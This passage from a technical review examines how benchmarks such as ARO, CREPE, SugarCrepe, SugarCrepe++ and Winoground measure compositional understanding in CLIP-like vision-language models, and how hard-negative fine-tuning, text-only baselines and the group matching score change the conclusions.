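A bag-of-words model treats a sentence as an unordered collection of words. The shuffling experiment shows that a model could do well on retrieval by behaving this way. It does not show that contrastive training caused the failures, which Yuksekgonul and colleagues present as a hypothesis. CLIP's score on COCO Order also suggests that the label should be applied more narrowly. *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025) applies it only to the comparison between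 image and text.

### CREPE: new combinations, longer captions and scale

If attention to word order rarely helps a model on random batches, adding more random pairs may not make much difference. *CREPE* (Ma, Hong and colleagues, 2022) compared models trained on 12 million, 15 million and 400 million image–text pairs. The team searched each training set for objects, attributes, relations and their combinations, to test models on combinations missing from their training. A model might have seen "pink" and "car" many times but never "pink car".

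The models did worse on new combinations. When each foil changed one element, the share of pictures with the right caption ranked first fell by 3 to 5 points for models trained on the two smaller datasets and by up to 12.5 points for those trained on the largest, which has 400 million pairs. The models trained on the largest dataset still scored much higher overall, and Ma and colleagues note that the others may have dropped less because their scores were lower to begin with. The larger drop therefore does not show that more data made models worse at generalising.

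A second test used captions with 4 to 12 elements. Accuracy fell as captions got longer, approaching chance for foils with one replaced element and dropping below chance for foils with swapped elements. Ma and colleagues found no clear benefit from more training data or larger models on this test. The result for swaps is uncertain because human raters accepted only about 70% of the swapped captions as genuine foils. The rest may still fit the picture, in which case a model that prefers them has not made a mistake.

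### NegCLIP: putting the reversals into the batch

Yuksekgonul and colleagues proposed adding the missing reversals to the training batches. They made their model, NegCLIP, by training CLIP further on COCO with hard negatives, which are wrong captions or pictures that are close to the right ones. For each true caption, a program makes a false one by swapping two nouns, adjectives, adverbs, verb phrases or noun phrases. For example, "The horse is eating the grass and the zebra is drinking the water" might become "The zebra is eating the grass and the horse is drinking the water". For each picture, the batch also includes one of its three nearest neighbours in COCO, along with that neighbour's captions.

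With x_i and y_i as the vectors of picture i and its caption, and ỹ_j as the vector of the altered version of caption j, the loss for matching picture i to its caption becomes

$$-\log\frac{e^{t\,x_i\cdot y_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{t\,x_i\cdot y_j}+\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{t\,x_i\cdot \tilde y_j}}$$

The second sum in the denominator is new. A model that ignores word order gives y_i and ỹ_i the same score, so its loss is now at least 0.69 for almost every picture instead of only a few. The loss for matching a caption to its picture has no such term, because an altered caption has no matching picture.

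As a control, Yuksekgonul and colleagues also trained CLIP on COCO without hard negatives.

| | CLIP | Trained on COCO only | NegCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARO, relation | 59% | 63% | 81% |
| ARO, attribute | 62% | 65% | 71% |
| COCO Order | 46% | 36% | 86% |
| Flickr30k Order | 59% | 50% | 91% |
| ImageNet (naming the main object) | 75% | 74% | 72% |
| COCO retrieval, right caption first | 50% | 59% | 56% |

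NegCLIP was the best model on relations, and it lost little performance on ordinary tasks. Training it took only five passes through COCO on a single graphics card.

NegCLIP's result looks less favourable when relations are scored separately. It reached 99% on "wearing" and 100% on "standing on", where reversing the sentence usually makes it absurd, as in "the shirt is wearing the man". On left and right, where both orders are plausible, it stayed at 50%. On "behind" it scored 29%, down from CLIP's 56%, but the control also fell, to 34%, so most of that drop comes from training on COCO. If every item is weighted equally, NegCLIP's relation score is about 59% rather than 81%. These results would be expected if the model had learned which sentences sound wrong more than how to compare them with a picture.

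### SugarCrepe: how far a model gets without the picture

*SugarCrepe* (Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) measured how well models can pick the correct caption from the wording alone. It used two text-only models: Vera, which estimates how plausible a statement is, and a grammar checker. Each chose the caption it scored higher. The paper compared them with 17 versions of CLIP on ten tasks from ARO, CREPE and VL-CheckList, another benchmark that replaces words by rule. On nine of the ten tasks, one of the text-only models beat every version of CLIP.

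| Task | Better text-only model | Best of 17 CLIP models |
|---|---|---|
| ARO, relation | 61.7% (Vera) | 53.9% |
| ARO, attribute | 82.6% (Vera) | 63.4% |
| COCO Order | 74.3% (grammar) | 44.9% |
| CREPE, swapped elements | 70.8% (Vera) | 32.7% |
| VL-CheckList, relation | 85.7% (Vera) | 77.0% |
| VL-CheckList, object | 82.5% (Vera) | 87.9% |

A foil's wording can reveal that it is wrong. For the COCO caption "A woman standing behind a fence looking at an elephant", a rule that swaps two nouns produces "A fence standing behind a woman looking at an elephant". A fence cannot look at an elephant, so a plausibility model can reject this foil whatever the picture shows. For SugarCrepe, ChatGPT wrote "An elephant standing behind a fence looking at a woman", which could well describe a real photograph. To reject it, a model has to locate the woman and the elephant in the picture.

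Hsieh and colleagues built the benchmark from COCO in three stages. First, they had ChatGPT replace, swap or add an object, attribute or relation, with instructions to keep the sentence fluent and logical. Next, they checked the results by hand and removed foils that still fitted the picture. Finally, they balanced the remaining pairs. For each pair they computed two gaps:

$$g_1=\text{Vera}(\text{caption})-\text{Vera}(\text{foil}),\qquad g_2=\text{Grammar}(\text{caption})-\text{Grammar}(\text{foil})$$

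For every group of pairs whose score gaps under the two text-only models were near (g₁, g₂), SugarCrepe kept an equal number with gaps near (−g₁, −g₂), so the foil is the more plausible sentence about as often as the caption is. Both models scored between 49% and 50% on the 7,512 remaining items.

They then repeated the hard-negative training and tested the resulting models on both types of foil. To make the comparison fair, they also used the older rules to generate foils for COCO captions. Each row of the table compares a model trained on the named type of hard negative with a control trained on COCO alone.

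| Hard negatives in training | Rule-made foils of the same type: control → trained | SugarCrepe foils of the same type: control → trained |
|---|---|---|
| Replaced words | 77.1% → 94.5% | 84.8% → 88.3% |
| Swapped words | 68.8% → 94.5% | 70.8% → 76.2% |

For swapped words, a gain of almost 26 points shrinks to about 5. People scored 99.5% on the same SugarCrepe items. CLIP without further training scored 63.3%, so ordinary training on COCO raised the score more than the hard negatives did. SugarCrepe's pictures and captions also come from COCO.

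Hsieh and colleagues conclude that the trained models had learned to detect traces of the rules. The loss allows this because an altered caption is wrong for every picture in the batch. The text encoder can therefore lower the loss by moving every odd-sounding sentence away from all the pictures, without distinguishing a picture of a horse eating from one of a zebra eating.

SugarCrepe also shows the effect of scale more clearly than CREPE did. In one family of CLIP models, the smallest was trained on 13 million examples and the largest on 13 billion. Between the two, accuracy rose from 56.9% to 95.5% on replaced objects, which test whether a model recognises which objects are present, but only from 50.8% to 65.0% on swapped objects. The largest model also had a bigger network, so the gains are not due to data alone.

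### Hard positives: rewordings a model should accept

A model that rejects every altered caption does well on a test where every altered caption is wrong. Two studies from 2024 therefore added hard positives, which are reworded captions that still fit the picture.

*The Hard Positive Truth about Vision-Language Compositionality* (Kamath, Hsieh and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a picture of brown grass. The caption "blue grass" is a hard negative because it names the wrong colour, and "chestnut grass" is a hard positive because it rewords the caption harmlessly. CLIP scored "brown grass" at 0.236, "blue grass" at 0.240 and "chestnut grass" at 0.249, so it wrongly ranked blue above brown. A version trained on hard negatives scored them at 0.152, 0.143 and 0.134. It correctly ranked brown above blue, but it wrongly ranked chestnut below blue.

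Kamath and colleagues added a hard positive, a reworded caption that is still true, to 27,443 items with a replaced word and 28,748 items with swapped attributes. For example, they added "cutting board near pan" to a replaced-word item with the true caption "cutting board next to pan" and the foil "cutting board far from pan". A model passes an item only if it scores both true captions higher than the foil, which happens by chance a third of the time. The table gives results for the replaced-word items. DAC-LLM and SVLC are versions of CLIP trained on hard negatives that programs and language models produced by replacing words.

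| | Original caption beats foil | Both true captions beat foil | Foil falls between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 50% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| CLIP | 61.6% | 46.8% | 23.2% |
| NegCLIP | 68.6% | 52.1% | 21.5% |
| SVLC | 76.6% | 44.5% | 39.9% |
| DAC-LLM | 87.6% | 48.9% | 40.1% |
| Humans | 97% | 97% | 0% |

DAC-LLM leads CLIP by 26 points on the original test but by only 2 on the stricter one. A stricter rule lowers the score of any imperfect model, so how often a model accepts the rewording once it has accepted the original is a better comparison than the drop in score, which Kamath and colleagues emphasise. Calculated from the table, this rate is about 76% for CLIP and NegCLIP but only 56% for DAC-LLM. Training on hard negatives therefore does not always make a model reject rewordings. The problem was worst in models trained to reject replaced words.

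The average scores show the same problem. DAC-LLM averaged 0.160 for the original captions, 0.134 for the foils and 0.131 for the rewordings, compared with CLIP's 0.234, 0.226 and 0.229. DAC-LLM's lower scores overall matter because people also use match scores to filter training data and judge generated images.

Results on swapped attributes look better. NegCLIP passed 56.7% of the stricter items and CLIP 49.6%, so NegCLIP kept most of its gain over CLIP. But these items come from ARO's attribute test, where Vera picked the right caption 82.6% of the time without the image. A model that only scores "the open cat" as implausible would still accept both "the crouched cat and the open door" and "the open door and the crouched cat", so this part of the test controls for sensitivity to rewording but not for plausibility.

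Kamath and colleagues then trained CLIP on 591,753 COCO captions, each with one hard negative and one hard positive. This model passed 58.0% of the replaced-word items, against 55.7% for a version trained without the hard positives, and it scored the foil between the two true captions less often (16.9% against 21.0%). The benefit did not transfer well between swaps and replacements. A model trained only on swaps passed 51.6% of the replaced-word items, and one trained only on replacements passed 55.6% of the swapped items, against 61.1% for a model trained on both.

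The other study, *SUGARCREPE++ Dataset* (Dumpala, Jaiswal and colleagues, 2024), extends SugarCrepe by adding a second true caption to 4,757 items. A language model wrote the new captions, and two experts corrected them. For a picture described as "A tractor and two boats beside the water", the new caption is "Couple of boats and a tractor located next to the water". The foil, "A tractor and two boats far from the water", shares more words with the original than the new caption does. As in the first study, both true captions must score higher than the foil.

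| What the foil changes | CLIP | NegCLIP | SVLC | Humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects swapped | 45.2% | 55.3% | 43.0% | 100% |
| Attributes swapped | 45.2% | 58.0% | 48.4% | 96.7% |
| Object replaced | 86.8% | 89.5% | 80.9% | 100% |
| Attribute replaced | 65.6% | 69.4% | 57.0% | 100% |
| Relation replaced | 56.3% | 52.3% | 47.3% | 100% |

NegCLIP beats CLIP on four of the five types, so part of its improvement remains under this control. The exception is replaced relations, where NegCLIP's accuracy was four points higher than CLIP's in SugarCrepe but is four points lower once the rewording counts. SVLC does worse than CLIP on every type except swapped attributes.

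Dumpala and colleagues also compared the captions with each other, without the picture. When the foil swapped two objects, CLIP's text encoder placed the two true captions closer to each other than either was to the foil in only 19.7% of items, and NegCLIP's did so in 34.7%. People picked out the foil from the text alone 96.7% of the time. Shared wording often affects similarity in the text encoder more than shared meaning does, and hard-negative training only partly corrects this.

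### The 2025 audit

SugarCrepe's balancing removed the clues that two text models could detect. In *A Good CREPE needs more than just Sugar*, Udandarao, Cherti and colleagues (2025) checked whether other clues remained. They surveyed 17 benchmarks, including SVO-Probes, VALSE and Winoground, and compared the probability of true and false captions in 12 of them. The differences were largest in ARO, CREPE, VL-CheckList, VALSE, SugarCrepe and ColorFoil (a test of colour words). For three of these, the paper reports full scores for models that never receive the picture.

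Their simplest method used LLaMA-2, a text-only language model, to pick the more probable caption. They computed the probability both for the whole caption and as an average per token (a word or piece of a word). The whole-caption probability favours short captions, because each additional token lowers it. They also trained captioning models, which learned what captions usually look like, and tested them without pictures. Some of these models had further training on COCO.

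| | CLIP | LLaMA-2, whole caption | LLaMA-2, per token | Best captioning model without pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SugarCrepe | 72.9% | 70.9% | 52.5% | 82.4% |
| VL-CheckList | 71.6% | 71.1% | 58.3% | 79.2% |
| VALSE | 64.0% | 63.8% | 65.4% | 62.8% |

Length explains much of LLaMA-2's SugarCrepe score. When the foil adds an object, it is almost always longer than the caption, so choosing the shorter sentence gets most of these items right. LLaMA-2 was right on 92.0% of them using the whole-caption probability but on only 16.3% using the average per token.

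The swap items are more troubling because both captions use nearly the same words, and these items are SugarCrepe's closest to a test of binding. The best captioning model overall, without pictures, scored 74.4% on swapped objects and 78.4% on swapped attributes, while CLIP, with pictures, scored 61.4% and 64.0%. CLIP was well ahead only on replaced objects, with 90.9% against 71.6%.

Udandarao and colleagues also explain why the balancing failed. The grammar model that Hsieh and colleagues used for balancing averaged 52.7% on SugarCrepe, close to chance. Two related models with different training scored 67.8% and 68.5%, and a larger language model, Flan-T5-XL, scored 79.5%. The true captions came from people and the foils from ChatGPT, so they differ in many small ways, and each text model responds to a different set of these differences. Balancing the scores of one or two models therefore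 leaves the other differences in place.

Such clues cast doubt on the gains from training on COCO, because that training can teach a model how real COCO captions read, and that knowledge alone is enough to score up to 82.4%. As on VALSE, they don't cast doubt on the low scores, since CLIP could have used the same clues.

Udandarao and colleagues recommend taking true and false captions from the same source, giving each picture more of both, and scoring several pictures and captions together, as Winoground does.

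### Fine-tuning methods of 2025

Newer methods try to teach a model which changes to a caption matter and which do not. Kwon, Min and Sohn (2025), in *Enhancing Compositional Reasoning in CLIP via Reconstruction and Alignment of Text Descriptions*, combine hard negatives with two further tasks for the text encoder. In the first, a separate, frozen language model must reconstruct another caption of the same picture from the vector of one caption alone, so the vector has to record who is doing what as well as which objects are present. The second pulls the vectors of a caption and its paraphrase together. They compared the resulting model, READ-CLIP, with other methods trained on the same 100,000 COCO samples.

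| | SugarCrepe | SugarCrepe++ | VALSE | What's Up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 73.2% | 60.0% | 67.4% | 41.0% |
| CE-CLIP | 86.0% | 55.7% | 76.0% | 40.7% |
| NegCLIP | 83.6% | 65.0% | 73.7% | 42.4% |
| READ-CLIP | 87.0% | 69.8% | 76.2% | 43.9% |

The three trained models score close together on SugarCrepe, only slightly above the 82.4% of the captioning model that was given no pictures. They differ more on SugarCrepe++, where CE-CLIP, an earlier method based on hard negatives, falls below plain CLIP, while READ-CLIP gains almost ten points. This gain is better evidence than the one on SugarCrepe because language models wrote both the rewording and the foil, so a model can't pass just by preferring human-written captions. But Kwon and colleagues trained READ-CLIP on COCO, which is also the source of SugarCrepe++. On What's Up, the test of prepositions, READ-CLIP gains only three points.

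Peleg, Singh and Hein (2025), in *Advancing Compositional Awareness in CLIP with Efficient Fine-Tuning*, warn about this overlap and trained most versions of their model, CLIC, on other image collections. CLIC's training places two unrelated pictures side by side and gives the combined image five captions. Of the four true captions, one joins the first sentence of each picture's description, one reverses their order, and two use later sentences. The fifth caption swaps one word between those first sentences, such as a noun for a noun, which normally makes it false. The training changes only the text encoder, and every second step uses ordinary single pictures to keep the model close to CLIP.

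| | SugarCrepe, swaps | SugarCrepe++, swaps | SugarCrepe++, replacements | Winoground, group score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 50% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 16.7% |
| CLIP | 62.7% | 45.7% | 69.5% | 8.7% |
| NegCLIP | 76.5% | 56.4% | 70.5% | 8.0% |
| DAC-LLM | 74.6% | 32.2% | 53.7% | 4.7% |
| TripletCLIP | 69.6% | 43.4% | 73.5% | 8.2% |
| CLIC, trained on RedCaps | 72.6% | 61.5% | 76.0% | 10.7% |

DAC-LLM and TripletCLIP, which also trains on pictures generated to match its wrong captions, both beat CLIP on SugarCrepe's swaps but fall below it when the test includes a rewording of the correct caption. CLIC gains 16 points on the swaps in SugarCrepe++. This is the strongest evidence here that fine-tuning can teach a model more than how captions are usually worded, because the version in the table was trained on RedCaps, a collection of pictures and captions from Reddit, rather than on COCO.

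Winoground is a harder control, because a model fails an item if it prefers one caption regardless of the picture, or one picture regardless of the caption. All seven earlier fine-tuned models that Peleg and colleagues tested scored below plain CLIP on Winoground. CLIC's group score was two points higher than CLIP's, or about eight of the 400 items, but was still below chance.

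## Reanalyses of Winoground: what the items demand and how the scoring rule counts

No fine-tuned dual encoder described so far has reached chance on Winoground's group score. The models may be failing to bind roles to objects, but there are two other possible explanations. Some items may require more than composition, such as making out the colour of someone's eyes in a small photograph. The scoring may also be too strict, because a model can favour the correct pairing overall and still fail one of the comparisons that make up the group score. Diwan and colleagues examined the items in 2022, and Zhu and colleagues examined the scoring rule in 2025.

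### What else the items demand

One member of Diwan's team went through all 400 items, took 29 pages of notes and sorted the recurring problems into six tags. The others checked the tags, and the team discussed each disagreement until they agreed. An item can have several tags. The table gives group scores, for which chance is 16.7%.

| Tag | Items | Example | CLIP | UNITER | LXMERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
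| Not compositional | 30 | "shedding its leaves" / "leaves its shedding" | 33.3% | 26.7% | 3.3% |
| Ambiguous | 46 | "the person with the kids is sitting" is true of both pictures | 13.0% | 8.7% | 0% |
| Hard to see | 38 | Which of two people has brown eyes | 0% | 5.3% | 2.6% |
| Unusual picture | 56 | A sad lollipop and a surprised one | 5.4% | 5.4% | 1.8% |
| Unusual text | 50 | "the brave in the face of fear", for people on a rollercoaster | 10.0% | 2.0% | 0% |
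| Complex reasoning | 78 | Which cup was filled first, judging by the steam | 3.8% | 3.8% | 1.3% |
| No tag | 171 | "there is a mug in some grass" / "there is some grass in a mug" | 8.2% | 7.0% | 4.1% |

The first tag marks items that may be too easy because a model can tell the two captions apart without working out how the words combine. In one of them, "leaves" is a noun in one caption and a verb in the other, so the captions are about different things. CLIP beat chance on all three of Winoground's scores only on items with this tag.

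The other tags mark extra difficulties. CLIP failed all 38 items tagged as hard to see. A model that passes 8% of items overall would fail all 38 only about 4% of the time, so the visual difficulty probably matters for CLIP. Most models at the time took low-resolution images as input and may not have received the necessary detail. Some of the reasoning items require knowledge that has little to do with sentence structure, such as the French words for hot and cold, or the fact that lizards are cold-blooded.

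Diwan and colleagues judge that the 171 untagged items test compositionality directly. CLIP passed only 14 of them, UNITER 12 and LXMERT 7, while a model with random scores would pass about 28. Models should have done well on these items if the extra difficulties in the tagged items were the main cause of the low scores. Those difficulties make Winoground a less pure test than its design suggests, but they do not explain why these models failed it.

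### Vision, language or the link between them

To pass an item, a model has to represent what each picture shows, distinguish the two captions, and connect the right caption to the right picture. Diwan and colleagues ran several experiments to find out which of these steps fails.

They first tested ordinary retrieval, by having each model score all 800 pictures against all 800 captions.

| | CLIP | UNITER | LXMERT |
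|---|---|---|---|
| Right picture ranked first for a caption | 32.9% | 20.1% | 5.9% |
| Right picture in the top ten | 81.3% | 55.3% | 26.5% |
| Right caption ranked first for a picture | 27.4% | 16.4% | 3.4% |
| Right caption in the top ten | 78.4% | 55.4% | 15.6% |

A model can rank the right picture for a caption in its top ten without being able to distinguish the item's two captions. LXMERT ranked the right picture in the top ten for only about a quarter of the captions, so it often fails before word order matters. CLIP succeeded for four-fifths of them. Diwan and colleagues suggest that CLIP handles unusual scenes better because it was trained on far more images than LXMERT or UNITER. Its group score is still no better than UNITER's, so that advantage did not help it decide which of two similar captions belongs to a picture.

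Another possibility is that the models encode the necessary information but fail because they score each pairing alone and were not trained on Winoground. To test this, Diwan and colleagues trained a small network to choose the better of two pairings, using the vector that UNITER or LXMERT computes from each picture and caption together. They trained it on 300 items, tested it on the other 100, and repeated this 11 times. Accuracy ranged from 48.5% to 59.5%, where chance is 50%. Control networks, trained and tested with half of the labels flipped, ranged from 42.2% to 58.5%. The joint vectors may therefore lack the information, but 300 items are few for training such a network, and Diwan and colleagues acknowledge that another method might find it.

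The remaining experiments tested whether the captions are too similar for the models to tell apart. Programs produced up to 22 rewordings of each caption using synonyms, paraphrases, a new word order, or translation into German and back. For example, "a human viewing a cat on a screen" became "a person who looks at a cat on a screen". Diwan and colleagues then checked whether the rewordings of an item's two captions formed separate groups in each model's internal vectors.

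In UNITER and LXMERT, a straight boundary completely separated the rewordings of one caption from those of the other in 81% to 85% of cases. For random divisions of the same rewordings, the figure was only 11% to 19%. In CLIP, a straight boundary almost never worked. But a small network that can learn curved boundaries, trained on some items and tested on others, matched rewordings to the right caption over 80% of the time with CLIP's text vectors, and never more than 60% with UNITER's and LXMERT's. A rewording often keeps much of its caption's word order, so the network may have relied partly on surface similarity. Even that would require CLIP's text vectors to contain some information about word order.

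Finally, they added the rewordings to the test by combining each caption's match score with those of its rewordings. They chose the mix that gave the highest group score on Winoground, which favours the method, but CLIP's group score rose only from 9.5% to 9.75%, UNITER's from 7.25% to 8.25% and LXMERT's from 2.75% to 3.25%. The text scores changed by a quarter of a point, or one item. Some rewordings were poor, such as one that turned the cat on the screen into a lion, and this may have limited the benefit.

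Diwan and colleagues conclude that the main problem is probably in combining vision and language, not in understanding the captions. The evidence is strongest for CLIP, whose text encoder distinguished captions that the whole model could not match to pictures. But they did not run equivalent experiments on the image encoder, so image vectors that lack the relevant detail would also explain the results.

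### The group matching score

All the scores above depend on Winoground's strict rule, under which both correct pairings must beat both wrong ones. Zhu and colleagues propose a looser measure, the group matching score. It compares the two possible ways of assigning the captions to the pictures, and an item passes if the correct assignment has the higher total:

$$s(C_1,I_1)+s(C_2,I_2)>s(C_1,I_2)+s(C_2,I_1)$$

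The earlier example failed the group score but passes under group matching, because the correct pairings add up to 0.66 (0.31 + 0.35) and the wrong ones to 0.64 (0.34 + 0.30).

To see exactly how the two rules differ, split the four scores into a mean μ, a caption effect a, an image effect b and a pairing effect g:

$$
\begin{aligned}
s(C_1,I_1)&=\mu+a+b+g &\qquad s(C_1,I_2)&=\mu+a-b-g\\
s(C_2,I_1)&=\mu-a+b-g &\qquad s(C_2,I_2)&=\mu-a-b+g
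\end{aligned}
$$

Any four scores have exactly one decomposition of this form. The caption effect is positive if the first caption scores higher than the second, averaged over both pictures, and the image effect is positive if the first picture scores higher than the second, averaged over both captions. Only the pairing effect depends on which caption goes with which picture, and it is positive if the correct pairings score higher on average than the incorrect ones.

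Substituting these expressions into the tests gives simple conditions:

- **Text score.** The first picture gets its own caption if a + g > 0, and the second if g − a > 0. Both hold only when g is larger than the size of a.
- **Image score.** g must be larger than the size of b, which is Anudeep and Poddar's condition in other symbols.
- **Group score.** Both conditions must hold, so g > |a| and g > |b|.
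- **Group matching score.** The correct total is 2μ + 2g and the wrong total is 2μ − 2g, so g only has to be above zero.

In the example, a is 0, b is −0.02 and g is 0.005. The pairing effect is positive but a quarter the size of the image effect.

Group matching depends only on the sign of g, so its chance level is 50%, compared with 16.7% for the group score. With k pictures and k captions, there are k! possible assignments, so the chance level of group matching is 1/k!.

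Diwan and colleagues' last experiment added reworded captions, which can even out a model's preference for one caption but do little about a preference for one picture. The picture preference alone could therefore have kept the group score low. However, the text score, which does not depend on that preference, did not improve either.

### Scores under the looser rule

Zhu and colleagues rescored five models on Winoground. For GPT-4.1, the match score comes from the probability that the model answers "yes" when asked whether the picture shows what the caption describes. SmolVLM is a very small generative model, with 256 million parameters.

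| | Group score | Group matching score | Matching score corrected for guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 16.7% | 50% | 0% |
| CLIP-B16 | 7.25% | 60.00% | 20% |
| SmolVLM | 7.25% | 61.75% | 24% |
| SigLIP-B16 | 10.25% | 67.00% | 34% |
| SigLIP-L16 | 13.00% | 69.50% | 39% |
| GPT-4.1 | 69.75% | 91.38% | 83% |

The last column is a rough calculation that assumes a model either reliably picks the right assignment for an item or picks at random. A model that reliably picked the right assignment on 34% of the items and picked at random on the rest would score 67% (34% plus half of the remaining 66%), the same as SigLIP-B16. The rise from 10.25% to 67% greatly exaggerates the improvement, because a model with random scores would also rise, from 16.7% to 50%.

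Another of Zhu and colleagues' results shows that most of the apparent jump comes from no longer requiring every comparison within an item to be right. They matched each picture separately to the higher-scoring of the two captions and counted the share of correct matches. SigLIP-B16 scored 62.0% and CLIP-B16 57.5%. This measure also has a chance level of 50%, but it does not use the constraint that each caption belongs to exactly one picture. Adding that constraint raises SigLIP's score by 5 points and CLIP's by 2.5.

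The dual encoders still score above chance. A model with random scores would score between 45% and 55% on 400 items about 95% of the time, and CLIP-B16 scored 60%. This agrees with Anudeep and Poddar's separate analysis of CLIP, whose counts imply that the correct pairings had the higher average score on 258 of the 400 items, or 64.5%.

The looser rule still blocks the shortcuts that Winoground was designed to block. If a model ignores word order or the pictures, g is exactly zero, which is a tie, and the rule still counts ties as failures.

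Easy items could explain part of the lead over chance. Zhu and colleagues do not report scores by Diwan's tags, but in the worst case, CLIP-B16 would have got all 30 non-compositional items right and matched 210 of the other 370, or 57%. That is still more than guessing would normally produce. So these dual encoders have some information about which caption belongs to which picture, though it gives the right answer only somewhat more often than chance. Their group scores did not show this.

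### SimpleMatch: turning a match into a group score

Zhu and colleagues also show that a model can convert a correct match into a pass under the original rule. They call the procedure SimpleMatch:

1. For each item, add up the match scores for both possible assignments.
2. Treat the assignment with the higher total as correct, without checking the true answer.
3. Train the model on these chosen pairings until it fits them closely, so that each chosen pairing outscores its rivals.
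4. Compute the ordinary group score.

After training, an item passes the group score if the choice in step 2 was right. If the choice was wrong, training has reinforced the mistake and the item fails. The group score after perfect training therefore equals the group matching score before it, so Zhu and colleagues report the matching score directly. The 91.38% for GPT-4.1 is a matching score, not a group score measured after training.

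SimpleMatch can make the two measures agree, but the extra training adds no knowledge about the items and only stores a decision that the model's scores had already determined. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that a model with random scores would reach an expected group score of 50% with the same procedure.

### Test-time matching

The second method, test-time matching, can change the decisions as well. It trains the model repeatedly on its own most confident answers:

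1. Find the best assignment for each item, as in SimpleMatch.
2. Measure how far its total is ahead of the next best assignment.
3. Keep only the items whose lead exceeds a threshold. The starting threshold usually keeps about 15% to 30% of them.
4. Train the model on the kept assignments as if they were correct.
5. Lower the threshold and repeat with the updated model, until nearly all items are included. The dual encoders went through ten rounds.

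This can work because assignments with a larger lead are more often correct. Training on them first may teach the model a distinction that corrects some of its less confident answers. On Winoground, a falling threshold raised SigLIP-B16's accuracy from 67.0% to 72.5%, and a fixed one raised it to 70.1%. A threshold that started at zero and rose left accuracy at 67.0%, because the model fitted all its early mistakes in the first round.

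The other gains on Winoground were 5.4 points for CLIP-B16, 3.3 for SigLIP-L16 and 1.6 for SmolVLM. On MMVP-VLM, another test with two pictures and two captions per item, SigLIP-B16 reached 89.4%, slightly above the 88.5% that GPT-4.1 reached without the extra training. The difference is about the size of the variation between runs.

Tests with one picture and several captions give better evidence for test-time matching, because the two scoring rules give the same score there. On What's Up, where a model chooses among four prepositions (chance is 25%), test-time matching raised CLIP-B32 from 30.6% to 56.8% on subset A and from 30.9% to 49.9% on subset B. Wording alone cannot explain these gains, since every set of objects appears with all four prepositions.

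SigLIP-B16 gained between 5 and 6 points on four parts of SugarCrepe, including a rise from 60.4% to 66.1% on swapped objects. These gains are harder to interpret, because a model trained on its own mostly correct answers could learn the differences in wording between SugarCrepe's human-written captions and ChatGPT's foils.

### Left and right on What's Up

Zhu and colleagues also rearranged What's Up into items with two pictures and two captions. In one such item, a mug is to the left of a plate in one picture and to the right of the same plate in the other. The last two columns of the table give the group matching score, for which chance is 50%.

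| CLIP-B32 | Group score | Group matching score | After test-time matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subset A, left/right | 0% | 40.8% | 95.9% |
| Subset A, on/under | 3.9% | 78.6% | 99.0% |
| Subset B, left/right | 0% | 55.9% | 82.8% |
| Subset B, in front/behind | 0% | 47.1% | 66.7% |

Under the looser rule, scores on three of the four sets were 41%, 47% and 56%, all compatible with guessing given only about 100 items in each set. Only on/under was clearly above chance, so the group score of 3.9% understated ability there.

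The rise from 40.8% to 95.9% is remarkable because the model started with more wrong answers than right ones and was given no correct answers to learn from. One explanation is that every item in the set has the same contrast. If CLIP's picture vectors differ consistently between "mug on the left" and "mug on the right", training on its own answers can push the model towards applying one rule to all the items. That rule may be correct or exactly reversed, so the final score could be near 100% or near zero, depending on whether the first, most confident answers were mostly right.

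The choice of settings matters for the same reason. Zhu and colleagues used different thresholds and learning rates for different models and tests. They write that they departed from their usual starting threshold where this improved performance, giving these rearranged What's Up sets as an example. If they judged performance by the test's own answers, the choice of settings could have helped select the correct rule over the reversed one. That would weaken their claim that the method works without external supervision. The concern is smaller for Winoground because all three starting thresholds they compared produced gains.

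These results suggest that CLIP's picture vectors contain information about position that the model had not connected to words such as "left". But the model was scored on the same pictures it had trained on, so the figures do not show whether it could tell left from right in new photographs.

### How much ability was hidden

Zhu and colleagues ask why models that are useful in practice score no better than guessing on these tests. They argue that the group score is part of the reason, because it "imposes unnecessary constraints" and can count a correct matching as wrong. They report that the correct assignment often has the higher total on failed items, and that SimpleMatch can turn such items into passes. Test-time matching brings further gains, even where the scoring rule makes no difference. *Making AI smarter without more training data*, a university news article (Danelski, 2026), goes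 further and describes the method as "enabling AI systems to reason more like humans".

Whether the constraints are unnecessary depends on what the score is for. The group matching score is the better measure of whether a model has any information about which caption fits which picture. A general preference for a brighter or more typical photograph is not evidence about compositionality, and it can hide a real but small pairing effect.

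In ordinary use, however, a model that scores the same picture higher for both captions causes errors. A search for "a mug in some grass" returns the wrong picture if the model scores the photograph of grass in a mug higher. Group matching corrects this only because it uses both captions, both pictures and the fact that they pair off one to one. A search engine or a program that checks a single caption doesn't have that information.

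Zhu and colleagues respond to part of this objection with a version that does not use information about which pictures and captions form an item. It matches all 800 Winoground captions to the 800 pictures at once, choosing the assignment with the highest total score. SigLIP-B16 got 44.4% of the pairs right, and 46.8% after test-time matching. They note that this is far above its group score of 10.25%, but the two figures measure different things. A model that always found the right item and then guessed between its two captions would get 50% of the pairs right. The result therefore shows that SigLIP can often find the right item, but does not show that it can tell the two captions apart. The method also still relies on every caption having exactly one picture.

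The case for hidden ability is stronger for GPT-4.1. It scored 69.75% under the strict rule, and the correct assignment had the higher total in about seven in ten of the items it failed. For the dual encoders, the looser rule changes the conclusion from "no better than chance" to "somewhat better than chance".

### Comparing the scores with people's

Zhu and colleagues describe GPT-4.1's 91.38% on Winoground as the first result to exceed estimated human performance of 85.5%, but the two figures use different scoring rules. Thrush and colleagues computed the human figure with the strict group score, from yes-or-no judgements of single image-caption pairings.

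The human score under group matching is at least 85.5%, and probably higher, because every item that passes the group score also passes group matching. The magnifying-glass item, for example, failed the group score because of a tie on one caption. Workers preferred the right picture for the other caption, so the item would pass group matching.

The human figure is also uncertain. Thrush and colleagues give it a 95% confidence interval of about 74% to 97%, which includes 91.38%. They treat the perfect score of the experts who wrote the items as the upper bound. Under the strict rule, GPT-4.1 scores about 16 points below the crowd workers.

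## Tests that keep the scene fixed and change one detail

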